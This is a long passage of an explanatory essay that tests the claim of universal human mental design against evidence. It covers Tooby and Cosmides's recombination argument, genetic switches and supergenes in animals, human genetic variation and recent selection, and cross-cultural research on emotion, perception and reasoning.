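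The two sexes differ in a radical, coordinated way. Tooby and Cosmides ask what would happen if only women carried the genes for female organs and only men carried the genes for male ones. Their children would inherit a random half of each set and would have incomplete versions of both systems. A switch gene avoids this problem. Everyone carries both sets of instructions, and the switch contains none of them. Recombination cannot break up a single gene, and it doesn't damage the instructions because each parent passes on a full set of both.

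Tooby and Cosmides identified the human switch as the gene for the H-Y antigen, a protein found in males. That was a reasonable guess when they wrote, but later in 1990 geneticists identified a different Y-chromosome gene, SRY, as the switch, and it has replaced the earlier candidate in textbooks. The correction does not affect the argument, since SRY is also a single gene that sets off the activity of many others.

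The environment can also determine which form an individual develops. In alligators, the temperature of the eggs determines the sex of the young, and in ants a female larva's diet determines whether she becomes a worker or a queen. Tooby and Cosmides thought that such cues usually suited behaviour better than genetic switches did. A genetic switch commits an individual at conception, before any information about its future environment is available, so a person born to be aggressive might grow up where aggression is severely punished. With a cue, the same person could develop to suit local conditions. They suggested, for example, that violent treatment in childhood might be a sign of a violent society and might permanently change how readily someone becomes aggressive. They offered this, without testing it, as a possible explanation of why abused children are more often aggressive as adults.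 A genetic switch makes sense mainly where the commitment must come early and no reliable cue is available, as with a mammal's reproductive organs.

Yudkowsky dismisses other switches on the grounds that the better design would win. This reasoning fails when each design does best while it is rare, because then neither is better in general. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Tooby and Cosmides describe a moth species that can be brown or green. Birds learn to look for whichever colour is more common, so moths of the rarer colour survive better and increase until the advantage reverses, and both colours persist indefinitely.

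The same can hold for behaviour. In a standard model from game theory, "hawks" fight over food and "doves" retreat. A hawk does well among doves but gets badly hurt among hawks. If the food is worth V and losing a fight does harm C, with C larger than V, the population settles where animals play hawk in a fraction V/C of encounters. With V = 2 and C = 10, that is one fifth. A fifth of the animals could be hawks for life, made so by a switch, or every animal could play hawk a fifth of the time. Both give the same average payoff in the model, so frequency-dependent selection makes lasting types possible but does not show that they exist.

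Tooby and Cosmides therefore set three tests for anyone who claims that two personality types, such as extraverts and introverts, evolved separately. The differences between them must come as a package, the package must make sense as a strategy, and each type must do worse as it becomes more common, in a way that predicts the proportions found. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that had passed all three. This reflected the evidence at the time, and calculations about recombination can't show that such a trait is impossible. Their position is better than Yudkowsky's in this respect, because he allowed only one exception, while the theory allows any number.

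### Three houses with one plan

If the argument is right, natural selection should have removed most functional differences between people's genes. Yet by the 1980s biologists had found enormous numbers of them. Tooby and Cosmides attributed much of this variety to disease. A germ can go through nearly a million generations in the lifetime of one human host, enough to adapt closely to that person's proteins. In a family of clones, a germ adapted to one member would be adapted to all. Sexual reproduction gives each child a new combination of proteins, and people with rare proteins have an advantage because fewer germs are adapted to them. This selection is frequency-dependent, as with the moths, so it preserves many alleles.

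Tooby and Cosmides use an analogy to explain how people's proteins can vary so much while their bodies still work alike. They imagine three houses built to the same plan, in wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house cannot move on to the brick one, but a human visitor would find the kitchen in the same place in all three. Similarly, two people's proteins may differ enough to hinder a germ passing from one to the other, but too little to change what an organ does.

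Some genetic differences do affect the brain. Tooby and Cosmides compared their effect to 10,000 microscopic injuries, and a few larger ones, scattered at random through otherwise identical brains. They expected these differences to account for much of the inherited variation in tastes, talents and temperament, and thought most of that variation served no purpose. They also described a less obvious source of heritable differences, called reactive heritability. If everyone has a mechanism that makes them aggressive when aggression is likely to succeed, strong people will be aggressive more often than weak ones. Strength is partly inherited, so aggressiveness will be too, even though everyone has the same mechanism.

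The case for universality depends little on the theory that disease drives sexual reproduction, because the pⁿ calculation assumes only that genes get reshuffled. The disease theory matters because it offers a reason why so much genetic variety need not mean variety of design.

### What follows if the argument is sound

The argument supports a conclusion about the genes people carry. If a system needs many separately inherited genes, each of little use without the rest, it cannot persist in some members of an interbreeding population while others lack the genes for it. Two such systems also cannot persist side by side if the members with one lack the genes for the other. Switches or cues can still give adults different working mechanisms.

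Genetics also doesn't reveal which mental traits are systems of this kind. Height depends on a great many genes, but their effects mostly add up, so a person who lacks a few of them is only a little shorter. If kindness is like height, the calculation doesn't apply to it. If kindness depends on a mechanism with interlocking parts, the mechanism should be universal, but someone has to show that the parts exist and fit together. For this, Tooby and Cosmides relied on the analogy with bodily organs and on the difficulty of programming even simple mental tasks.

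The formula also counts against the idea that everyone has a complete set. If a mechanism needs 1,000 genes, and mutation has broken each of them in one person in 10,000, the share of people with every gene intact is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, so about one person in ten has at least one broken gene. One commenter on the 2008 post suggested that if there are enough such mechanisms, most people might be missing several. How much this matters depends on whether a single broken gene disables a mechanism or only makes it work a little worse.

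Finally, the argument applies only to populations that interbreed, directly or through a chain of intermediate populations. Groups that stayed apart for long enough could develop different designs, as separate species do. The case for all of humankind therefore also depends on how little time has passed. A gene with a 1% advantage takes roughly 70,000 years to spread, so ten genes that had to spread one after another would take about 700,000 years. People began to move out of their ancestral environment only some 50,000 years ago. According to the 2010 LessWrong post *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, even Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who dispute psychic unity in *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, agree that this was probably too short for new complex adaptations. They argue from minor adaptations, which can spread much faster and may still have powerful effects.

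## Do animal morphs and human genetic variation break the rule?

The argument about recombination applies to any animal that reproduces sexually, so biologists can check it against other species. The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson did so in *Adaptive Genetic Variation and Human Evolutionary Psychology* (1994). Many species contain genetically distinct types that live in different ways, and Wilson saw no reason why humans could not. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, the philosopher David Buller developed Wilson's critique into three objections: such types exist, selection also acts on differences of degree, and a single gene can separate two adaptive designs.

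### Three kinds of male isopod

Buller's main example is *Paracerceis sculpta*, a marine isopod (a crustacean related to the woodlouse) that breeds inside sponges on the shores of the Gulf of California. Its males come in three morphs. Alpha males are the largest, with an average length of 6.55 millimetres according to Shuster (1992), *The Reproductive Behaviour of α-, β-, and γ-Male Morphs in Paracerceis sculpta*. They use enlarged appendages at the tail end to guard the cavity of a sponge, and Shuster, in *Alternative Reproductive Behaviors*, counted zero to eleven females per alpha. Beta males are about two thirds as long as alphas and look like females. They imitate female courtship to get past the alpha, then mate with the females inside. Gamma males are tiny, look like juveniles, and sneak in.

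A male's type depends on his genes. According to *Genetic interaction between male mating strategy and sex ratio*, brothers who differ in type also tend to carry different versions of a gene for a common enzyme. But across the whole population, a male's version of that gene is not associated with his type. This makes sense if a single place on the chromosome controls type and the enzyme gene lies close to it. Parents usually pass the two on together, but over many generations recombination separates them.

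If one type left more offspring than the others, it should eventually replace them. Shuster and Wade (1991), in *Equal mating success among male reproductive strategies in a marine isopod*, therefore compared the three male types in monthly samples over two years and found that their average reproductive success was the same. Alphas are much more common than the other two types, making up 81% of the 555 males in Saunders and Shuster's *Bateman Gradients and Alternative Mating Strategies in a Marine Isopod*, compared with 15% for betas and 4% for gammas.

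Individual males also differ enormously in their success, since one alpha may guard many females while his neighbour has none. Biologists measure this spread with the opportunity for selection,

I = V / W²,

where V is the variance in reproductive success and W is its average. Shuster and Wade calculated how much of the spread lay between the three types, and it was less than 0.10%. A male's type therefore gives almost no clue to how many offspring he will have.

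Saunders and Shuster later gave 41 males between one and five females each, one after another. They found no significant difference between the types in the number of young per female, though with only about fourteen males of each type they could have missed a small difference. In the sponges, the types do well in different conditions. Betas and gammas tend to do better than the alpha in their sponge, particularly when there are many females.

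Buller calls such cases a clear violation of Tooby and Cosmides's assumptions. They do contradict Yudkowsky, who allowed one exception and expected the better of two designs to win. But Tooby and Cosmides had accepted that a genetic switch can choose between designs, and a breeding study should trace such a switch to one controlling location. Buller takes the argument from their 1992 chapter, but they discuss switches most fully in their 1990 paper. The isopod also fits their view of when switches are worth having, because a male must commit early to a certain body size. Still, it shows that switches can produce several types within one sex, each with its own behaviour.

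### Differences of degree and single genes

Buller's second objection is that Tooby and Cosmides treat differences of degree as if selection did not act on them. His counterexample is the origin of the sexes. Long ago, sex cells varied only in size. Large ones could store more nutrients and small ones were better at reaching the large ones, while medium-sized ones did neither well. Selection favoured both extremes, and this difference of degree became the difference between eggs and sperm.

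This is a good example, but Buller misstates what Tooby and Cosmides assumed. In their account, nearly all evolution works through small changes of degree. They allowed that single genes can adjust a mechanism, and that the effects of many such genes can add up. They also thought it unlikely that the best threshold for anger was exactly the same everywhere, so slight differences between populations might be adaptive. But they expected adaptive differences of this kind to be a small part of human genetic variation, and most of the rest to be noise. The recombination argument can't settle whether they were right, because it doesn't cover traits that vary by degree, such as anger thresholds and height.

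The third objection concerns SRY, the gene that starts male development. Buller says that Tooby and Cosmides wrongly expect people with different adaptations to differ in hundreds of genes, when the different designs of men and women come from just one. But Tooby and Cosmides had used the same example to make the same point. The disagreement is instead about how common such genetic switches are. Wilson thought that single genes could cause many other adaptive differences between humans, whereas Tooby and Cosmides expected few, and sex was the only clear human example either side had.

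### Supergenes in birds and ants

Tooby and Cosmides made a riskier claim in a footnote to the 1990 paper. They denied that genetic systems create females the way an engineer might, by joining all the genes for female organs into one block and passing it only to daughters. They wrote that linkage between 20, 50, 100 or 1,000 cooperating genes is "simply not observed—and not expected". They did not limit this statement to humans, although they did limit another sentence in the footnote that way.

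Geneticists have since found many large blocks of this kind, called supergenes. Most involve an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that has broken out and rejoined back to front. In an animal with one normal and one inverted copy, the two stretches do not line up properly. If they swap segments anyway, the resulting eggs or sperm often lack some genes and carry two copies of others. Embryos formed from these eggs or sperm usually die, so the surviving offspring nearly always inherit the whole stretch intact.

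| Species | Length in DNA letters | Genes | Approximate age | Behaviour that differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff, a wading bird | 4.5 million | Up to 125 | 3.8 million years, with a second version 0.5 million years old | How males compete and court |
| Red fire ant | Over 10 million | Several hundred | Up to a million years | Whether a colony accepts one queen or many |
| White-throated sparrow | 100 million | 1,000 | 2 to 3 million years | Aggression and care of the young |

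Male ruffs gather on display grounds in spring. *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion* describes three types of male. Independents, most of which have dark plumage, defend small courts on these grounds and are very aggressive. Satellites have paler plumage and form temporary alliances with Independents, and the two display to females together. Faeders look like females and do not display. Satellites carry one version of a chromosomal inversion and Faeders carry another. Embryos with two inverted copies do not survive, so every living Satellite or Faeder also has a normal copy.

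Gross (1996) cited a breeding study that attributed the difference between Satellites and Independents to two alleles at a single location. Twenty years later, DNA sequencing showed that the "single location" was the whole block. A breeding study can't distinguish a supergene from a single gene, so the isopod's switch might also contain more than one gene. Recombination is also not completely suppressed. *How inversion variants can shape neural circuitry* traces the Satellite version to an exchange of DNA between a Faeder copy and a normal one.

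Fire ant workers with only the normal version of their supergene accept one queen and kill any others. If some of the workers have the other version, the colony accepts many queens, as long as those queens carry it too. Among white-throated sparrows, birds with the inversion have white head stripes and are more aggressive, while birds without it have tan stripes and feed their young more. A white-striped bird nearly always pairs with a tan-striped one, which keeps both types common.

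The best evidence so far suggests that these blocks mostly adjust mechanisms the whole species already has, although they are large enough, in principle, to encode a new mental mechanism. In *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs* (2025), Loveland and colleagues investigated why Satellites and Faeders have much less testosterone in their blood than Independents. They identified one gene in the inversion, HSD17B2, which codes for an enzyme that converts testosterone into a weaker hormone, androstenedione. The gene was more active in the low-testosterone males, both in the blood and in parts of the brain involved in social behaviour. These males also made altered forms of the enzyme that worked faster than the original.

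All ruffs have a gene for this enzyme and a brain that responds to testosterone. Satellites and Faeders differ in how quickly they remove the hormone. Loveland and colleagues did not show that this one gene produces all the differences in plumage, size and courtship, and other genes in the block may contribute.

In 2020, Merritt and colleagues found something similar in white-throated sparrows. The sparrows' supergene contains the gene for an oestrogen receptor, a protein through which the hormone affects cells. White-striped birds make more of this receptor than tan-striped birds do in a part of the brain involved in aggression. When the researchers reduced its production there, white-striped birds were no more aggressive than tan-striped ones.

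Faeder males, which look and act like female ruffs, may use the same developmental programs as those females, and the same may be true of the isopod's beta males. If so, a few changes to existing genetic controls could produce a complex new type without building a new design from many separate genes.

Supergenes still contradict Tooby and Cosmides's claim that every member of a species carries the instructions for all its types, apart from the switch. An Independent ruff doesn't carry the Faeder's versions of up to 125 genes, and two parents without the inversion cannot produce a Faeder. Their footnote is harder to refute because it concerns genes that work together. Many genes in a supergene may have no effect on the type and may just have been inside the stretch of DNA when it flipped. Nobody has shown that a hundred of them work together to build one mechanism. But since large blocks of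 genes can last for millions of years, Tooby and Cosmides were too confident that recombination would always break them up.

### Large blocks in the human genome

Humans have one very large block, the Y chromosome, most of which never exchanges segments with another chromosome. Besides the switch for male development, it carries several genes that men need to make sperm, so it holds a small part of the male design itself.

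Many people also have an inversion on chromosome 8 that is about as long as the ruff's. Another, on chromosome 17, is about 900,000 DNA letters long, and its two forms probably separated more than two million years ago. People with two copies of either inversion are usually healthy.

These are good places to look for human versions of the Satellite and the Faeder. In *Genetic variants associated with subjective well-being, depressive symptoms, and neuroticism identified through genome-wide analyses* (2016), Okbay and colleagues reported that both inversions were associated with neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low, in about 171,000 people. Each inversion explained only a few hundredths of one per cent of the variation in neuroticism scores.

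Suppose an inversion explains 0.04% of the variation and makes up half of all copies in the population. If the effects of the two copies add up, the share of variation explained is

R² = 2p(1 − p)b²,

where p is the inversion's frequency and b is the effect of one copy, measured in standard deviations. With R² = 0.0004 and p = 0.5, b is about 0.03. A person with two copies would then score higher than a person with none about 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% if the inversion had no effect.

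These results do not exclude every kind of behavioural difference, because a questionnaire might miss a mechanism that rarely becomes active. But a large inversion does not by itself divide a species into types. An ornithologist can recognise a Faeder by watching it, whereas Okbay and colleagues needed well over a hundred thousand people to find the effect of a human inversion of similar length.

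### Thousands of small effects

Researchers long studied evolution and human differences separately. In *Evolutionary genetics*, Arslan and Penke attribute this partly to the methods that evolutionary psychologists borrowed from experimental psychologists, who usually average over their participants and treat the differences between them as noise. These methods and the assumption that complex adaptations are universal left evolutionary psychologists with little reason to study genetic differences.

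Geneticists can now compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people. Del Giudice (2025), in *Are heritable individual differences just genetic noise?*, writes that most measurable human traits are each influenced by a very large number of genetic variants, some common and some rare. This pattern does not look like a collection of genetic switches. Variants with large effects tend to be rarer and younger than those with small effects, a sign that natural selection keeps removing them.

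If a common genetic switch made some people extraverts and others introverts, a single place in the genome would explain a large share of the differences in extraversion, and even a fairly small study would detect it. Geneticists have found no such switch for any major personality trait. They could still have missed rare switches, or a switch for behaviour that personality questionnaires do not cover.

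Selection tends to favour one version of a gene over another, so it is not obvious why so much variation remains. In *The evolutionary genetics of personality* (2007), Penke, Denissen and Miller proposed different explanations for intelligence and personality. They attributed differences in intelligence largely to slightly harmful mutations that keep arising faster than selection can remove them. If mutations damage a gene at a rate u per generation, and each damaged copy reduces its carrier's offspring by a fraction s, damaged copies settle at a frequency of roughly

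q = u / s.

With u = 1 in 100,000 and s = 1%, one copy in a thousand is damaged. If intelligence depends on 5,000 such genes, and each person has two copies of each, the average person has ten damaged copies. Only about one person in 22,000 would have none. People would then differ mainly in how many small faults they have in the same design.

Penke, Denissen and Miller thought personality was different, because no level of a trait such as extraversion is best everywhere. A bold person may find more mates but have more accidents, and which effect matters more depends on the surroundings. Selection that favours different variants at different times and places can keep all of them in the population. This is one form of balancing selection, and another is selection that favours whichever type is rare.

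Genetic evidence offers little support for this second explanation. Del Giudice notes that direct tests for balancing selection have mostly found nothing, and that some researchers now regard heritable differences as useless or harmful. He argues that this conclusion is too strong, because the tests are less informative than people often believe and a trait can be useful even while selection removes many of the variants that influence it. Tooby and Cosmides's view that most heritable differences serve no purpose is therefore still open to dispute, but their claim about shared machinery doesn't depend on it. A useful difference in boldness could still be a difference in the setting of a mechanism that everyone has.

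### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Buller also argues that human minds have probably changed since people took up farming. Tooby and Cosmides had stressed that the time since then is a small part of the human past, but Wilson objected that the proportion is irrelevant and that what matters is how much selection can do in a given number of generations. There have been about 400 generations since farming began.

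Buller's evidence that this is enough includes an experiment by Reznick and colleagues (1997), who moved guppies from waters with many predators to waters with few. Within 18 generations, the descendants matured later and at a larger size, and had fewer litters with fewer but larger young. The biologist Kevin Laland says that slow selection was a reasonable assumption in 1990, but that biologists have since measured rates fast enough to put it in doubt. His comments appear in a symposium on Buller's book that opens with a review by Downes (2007), *Life After Evolutionary Psychology*.

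Geneticists can now use ancient DNA to look for such changes in humans directly. In *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation* (2024), Akbari and colleagues examined DNA from 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years and from 6,510 living people. They looked for variants that became steadily more or less common in a way that migration and chance could not easily explain, and identified 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably acted. For example, the main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease rose in frequency from about 0% to about 20% in 4,000 years.

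Akbari and colleagues also reported that groups of variants associated today with higher intelligence test scores and more years of schooling became more common, while those that raise the risk of schizophrenia became less common. Intelligence tests and modern schooling did not exist in the Bronze Age, and selection may have favoured the first groups for some other effect, such as better health. Akbari and colleagues caution that it is unclear which traits were useful in the past.

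Ancestry is another possible source of error. Several waves of migrants changed the population of Europe, and a variant can become common because its carriers arrived in large numbers. Scores that add up thousands of tiny effects are especially sensitive to uncorrected differences in ancestry. In 2019 two research teams showed that most of the earlier evidence for selection on height in Europe disappeared in data from a more uniform group of people. Akbari and colleagues designed their method to allow for ancestry, but the earlier height researchers had also tried to allow for it. Akbari and colleagues have stronger evidence for individual variants with large changes in frequency than they do about schooling or intelligence.

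Even if all these results are right, they concern changes in how common certain variants are. Tooby and Cosmides had already accepted recent selection of this kind for the ability to digest milk and for resistance to malaria. They also cited evidence that about 85% of human genetic variation is between members of the same group, 8% is between nations or tribes within a "race", and 7% is between "races". On average, a Peruvian farmer differs genetically from a neighbour about twelve times as much as the average Peruvian differs from the average Swiss. These figures don't rule out a difference in one important gene, but they fit poorly with the idea that each people has a separately evolved mind.

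### How much of strong universality survives

Tooby and Cosmides supported their claim about minds with an analogy to bodies. Any page of the textbook *Gray's Anatomy* describes people from all over the world, so they expected a textbook of mental mechanisms to do the same. Buller quotes Wilson's reply that "uniformity at the coarsest scale does not imply uniformity at finer scales". All humans have a brain with two hemispheres, but we can infer little from that about circuits much too small for an anatomy book. Buller adds that eyes and stomachs are far older than humankind, so their uniformity is weak evidence about mechanisms that evolved only in humans. Both points weaken the analogy, but the recombination argument doesn't need it, since recombination would scatter the genes of a new many-part mechanism just as it would those of an old one.

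Yudkowsky's "necessarily universal" rule is false as a law of biology. Isopods and ruffs have heritable types within one sex, and in ruffs the types differ in a whole block of genes, called a supergene. A more modest claim about humans fits the evidence well. Apart from sex differences and the effects of damaging mutations, no known group or personality type has inherited a complex mental mechanism whose genes other people lack. This claim is empirical, and discovering a human supergene with effects like the ruff's would refute it.

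The settings of the shared mechanisms vary between people, partly for genetic reasons. A calm person who imagines being insulted may therefore correctly predict that someone else would be angry but badly misjudge how angry.

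## How far do perception, emotion and reasoning differ between cultures?

People predict one another using their adult minds, which genes only partly shape. Two people could inherit the same plan for a mental mechanism but develop different mechanisms because they grew up differently. If that happened often, strangers from distant societies would be bad at predicting each other even if the genetic argument were correct.

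### Plasticity and finished modules

Buller argues that evolution gave humans a brain that builds its own specialised parts in response to its surroundings. In his account, genes first direct the growing brain to make far more cells and connections than it will keep. The cells then compete. Those that receive strong signals, mainly from the senses, keep their connections, while the others die or withdraw theirs. Buller holds that genes do not control this second stage, so experience largely determines which specialised circuits an adult has.

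Buller compares the brain to the immune system. Everyone inherits the machinery for making antibodies, but the antibodies in a person's blood depend on the germs that person has been exposed to. The machinery is an adaptation, and the antibodies are its products. He thinks the brain's plasticity is likewise the adaptation, and the circuits in an adult's brain are its products.

He does accept that some learning biases are innate. Infants prefer to look at any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and they don't prefer a real face to the blobs. Since faces surround nearly every infant, this crude bias is enough to start a process that leaves a large part of the adult brain devoted to recognising faces.

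Tooby and Cosmides can reply that innate psychology, as they define it, includes the programs that build mental mechanisms. A program that reliably turns an interest in blobs into a skill with faces could be an adaptation, like the program that turns a well-fed ant larva into a queen. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much detail people inherit. This disagreement still matters for predicting people, because on Buller's account two adults share a mechanism only if their childhoods were alike in the relevant way. Almost all children encounter faces, falling objects and other people's moods, but many grow up without schools or square rooms.

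Like the idea of dormant mechanisms, this reply makes a shared innate design harder to refute, because differences between adults no longer count against it. Studies of development are more informative. If children adopted in infancy from one society into another grew up to reason like their biological parents and unlike their new neighbours, that would be evidence of an inherited difference. If a response appears in people who never had the experience that supposedly creates it, learning is a poor explanation. Any lasting difference between adults can cause mistakes in empathic prediction, whatever produced it.

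### Brown's list of universals

In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky cited Donald Brown's work on human universals and the psychologist Paul Ekman's research on facial expressions as evidence that all humans share the same emotional machinery.

In *Human Universals* (1991), Brown re-examined six well-known cases that seemed to show how far cultures can differ, including Margaret Mead's report of an untroubled adolescence in Samoa, and argued that most of them did not hold up. He then described an imaginary "Universal People", who have only the traits that ethnographers have found everywhere. They gossip, joke, mourn their dead, style their hair and prefer sweet foods. Brown compiled the list from published descriptions of societies. Nobody has checked each of several hundred traits in several thousand societies, and an ethnographer who never saw a trait may not have thought to report its absence.

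Brown said that most of the entries on his list were "surface" universals of behaviour and speech rather than mental mechanisms. This limits what the list can show about innate psychology. A habit may be universal because it is useful and old, as cooking probably is, without any mental mechanism devoted to it. The entries are also very general. All peoples have etiquette, for example, but its rules differ between cultures.

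A surface universal can also have exceptions. In 2025 the anthropologists Manvir Singh and Kim Hill reported that the Northern Aché of Paraguay do not dance, and do not sing to their babies. Hill had spent about ten years with them. Parents calm infants with playful speech and funny faces instead. Singh and Hill think the Aché once had both customs and lost them, perhaps when their numbers collapsed or when they moved to reservations. If they are right, dance is no longer strictly universal, but the Aché may have the same innate capacity for it as anyone else.

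### Facial expressions

Ekman did his best-known experiment in the late 1960s among the Fore, a people of the New Guinea highlands who had seen few outsiders and almost no films. He and Wallace Friesen told each adult a very short story, such as one about a man whose child had died, and asked which of three photographed faces fitted it. The Fore usually chose the same face Americans would have, although they did not reliably tell fear from surprise. With only three faces to choose from, people could sometimes find the expected one by ruling out the others.

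Carlos Crivelli and colleagues published a harder test from the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, in 2016. They showed 68 children and adolescents a set of posed faces and asked them to point to the person who felt happy, afraid, angry, disgusted or sad. A comparison group in Spain chose the expected face in 83% to 100% of trials. The Trobrianders chose the smile for happiness in 58% of trials, and the expected faces for the other four emotions in 7% to 46%. In a related study, Trobrianders tended to see anger and threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners read as fear.

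This is strong evidence that not everyone reads the same faces in the same way. It doesn't show what Trobrianders' own faces do when they are afraid, because they were judging poses that Western researchers had selected. Nor is it evidence that they lack fear.

In 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to analyse spontaneous behaviour in six million online videos from 144 countries, looking for 16 kinds of facial expression and the contexts in which they occurred, such as weddings, sports and fireworks. About 70% of the pattern linking expressions to contexts was the same across 12 regions of the world. However, the software was trained to label expressions using the judgements of English speakers in India, and it could not measure what anybody felt. Unlike the Fore of the 1960s, people who post videos online have also seen many of the same films and many of each other's videos.

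In 2024 Jeffrey Brooks, Cowen and others asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate photographed expressions and to say in their own language what each one conveyed. They identified 28 dimensions of expression, of which 21 had much the same meaning in all six countries. These studies support a substantial overlap between cultures, greatest for smiling, but they also suggest that people can easily misread expressions from other cultures. Yudkowsky's statement that people everywhere show the same emotions with the same expressions fairly summarized Ekman's view in 2006, but it is too strong now.

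### The WEIRD critique

Psychologists rarely study people like the Fore and the Trobrianders. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) argued that psychologists routinely make claims about all of humanity after testing only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. One survey of leading journals had found that 96% of research participants came from countries with 12% of the world's population. Henrich and colleagues compared results from many societies on topics from vision to moral judgement, and concluded that WEIRD people are often outliers and among the worst populations to generalise from.

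Norenzayan and others tested how students from different cultures sort things into categories. Students saw a drawing of an object, such as a flower, and two groups of similar objects. In one group, every object shared a single feature with the target, such as a straight stem. In the other, the objects looked more like the target overall but had no single feature in common. European American students leaned towards the group with the shared feature, both when asked which group the target belonged to and when asked which it resembled. East Asian students were more inclined to go by overall resemblance. Changing the question from one wording to the other shifted East Asian students' answers by 0.67 standard deviations and European American students' answers by zero.

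Critics accepted that psychologists should test a wider range of people but questioned what the differences meant. *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?* (Baumard and Sperber, 2010) suggested that people may behave differently in economic games because they interpret the situation differently, even if they have no deep psychological differences. Other critics pointed out that psychologists had developed most of their tests with Western students and kept the ones that gave interesting results. Chinese rice farmers might now look like the outliers if they had founded psychology by testing their neighbours.

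### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The most famous case in the WEIRD paper is an optical illusion. Two lines have the same length, but the one with fins spreading outwards from its ends looks longer than the one with arrowheads. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues showed 12 versions of this figure to nearly 2,000 people from 16 groups around the world. American students saw the lines as equal only when the one with arrowheads was about a fifth longer. Henrich and colleagues could find no illusion in two of the groups, one of them the San foragers of the Kalahari.

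Segall attributed the difference to carpentry. In a square room, the line where two walls meet in a far corner has outward fins, formed by the edges of the ceiling and floor. The near corner of a building seen from outside looks more like a line with arrowheads. Someone who grows up among such corners might learn to treat the fins as signs of distance, and to see the line that seems farther away as longer. If this were right, it would be a clear example of what Buller describes, because people with the same inherited visual system would see differently as adults.

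Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the Müller-Lyer illusion almost certainly does not come from growing up around rooms with corners. In one experiment, guppies trained to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the line with outward fins when shown the illusion. Pigeons, parakeets and capuchin monkeys also see the illusion, and in the studies that reported results for individual animals, every animal saw it. The illusion also appears in figures made of dots or curves, which do not resemble the corners of a room.

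The Müller-Lyer illusion also works by touch. When blindfolded volunteers traced raised lines with a finger, the line with arrowheads had to be 30% longer than the other to feel the same length, compared with 28% when people looked at the figures. People blind from birth, who have never seen a corner, experience the touch version at least as strongly as sighted people.

The most striking evidence comes from nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, who were born with dense cataracts. Surgeons replaced the clouded lens in one eye, and the children tried the illusion within hours of the bandage coming off. All nine saw it in every version. If each child had simply guessed once, the chance of nine such answers would be

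(1/2)⁹ = 1/512,

and each child in fact answered several times. In 2022 Henrich and others objected that the sample was tiny, the measure crude and the children's earlier vision uncertain. The small sample matters little when every child gives the same result. The crude measure matters more, because asking which line looks longer shows that the illusion is present but not how strong it is. The experiment therefore rules out the idea that years of looking at corners create the illusion, but such experience might still strengthen it.

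Amir and Firestone also found serious problems in the original cross-cultural data. Segall's team excluded participants whose answers looked careless or biased, in some groups more than half of them. When everyone was included, the Zulu sample, many of whom lived in round houses, was closer to the Western samples. South African gold miners, who worked around rails and tunnels, were among the groups least susceptible to the illusion. So were the Bété of the Ivory Coast, whose houses, doors and windows were rectangular. One tester admitted to an impulse to correct respondents who gave unexpected answers. In a 1905 study, two forest peoples of southern India had shown the strongest illusion, ahead of the English.

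These problems make it doubtful that the differences Segall reported were real, but they do not show that the illusion is equally strong everywhere. Amir and Firestone say they cannot explain every pattern in the data.

Amir and Firestone also extend their argument to several other illusions, but newer evidence conflicts with this. Researchers compared urban people in Britain and the United States with people in a growing Namibian town and in remote Namibian villages, using many figures that nobody had tested across cultures before. They reported profound differences, including in effects that psychologists had assumed to be universal, such as the way people mentally complete a partly hidden shape. The team presents this as evidence against Amir and Firestone's view that culture plays a limited role. The two sets of results are compatible if some illusions come from very old parts of the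 visual system and others depend on what people have learned to look for. Telling them apart will take tests of infants and newly sighted people, like those for the Müller-Lyer illusion.

### Reasoning about cheats

Cosmides tested her theory of specialised mechanisms with a logic puzzle. People see four cards, marked R, J, 2 and 8, and must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with an R on one side has a 2 on the other. The right answer is R and 8, since only those could break the rule. In one study, 4% of people chose them. But when the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and each card showed one person's drink or age, 73% correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Cosmides attributed the difference to an evolved mechanism for catching people who take a benefit without meeting the condition for it.

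Buller explains the result without such a mechanism. The rule about cards states a fact, but the rule about beer imposes an obligation, which draws attention to whoever might be neglecting it. He cites several studies in which people did as well with realistic statements of fact as with obligations. He thinks people apply general logical principles to both kinds of rule.

In 2002 Lawrence Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides gave a version of the puzzle to the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon and mostly cannot read. The Shiwiar picked out potential cheats about as well as Harvard students did. Cosmides and her colleagues count this as support for an evolved mechanism. But people everywhere might also succeed by using the general logic Buller describes, or because every society has obligations and children learn about them early. The similarity is useful for predicting a Shiwiar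 hunter's behavior whichever explanation is right.

### Many Labs 2

Comparisons of two or three societies can mislead, because researchers are more likely to publish a difference than the absence of one. *Many Labs 2* (2018) avoided this by repeating 28 published experiments with the same materials on 15,305 people, in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. The researchers committed in advance to publishing whatever they found. Only about half of the original findings replicated.

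The researchers also divided the samples into WEIRD and less WEIRD by the country where they collected the data. After they corrected for the number of tests, just three of the 28 effects differed significantly between the two. One was the experiment with flowers, where the wording of the question mattered more in WEIRD samples (0.95 standard deviations) than in the others (0.56), the reverse of the original difference. The original study, however, had mainly predicted that European Americans would rely more on rules than East Asians whichever way the question was worded.

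In another case, a well-known cultural difference did not replicate. People tend to think an essay expresses its writer's real opinion even when they know someone else assigned the position. An earlier experiment found this bias to be much stronger in Americans than in Japanese (2.47 standard deviations against 0.74). In *Many Labs 2*, the bias was 1.81 standard deviations in WEIRD samples and 1.84 in the others.

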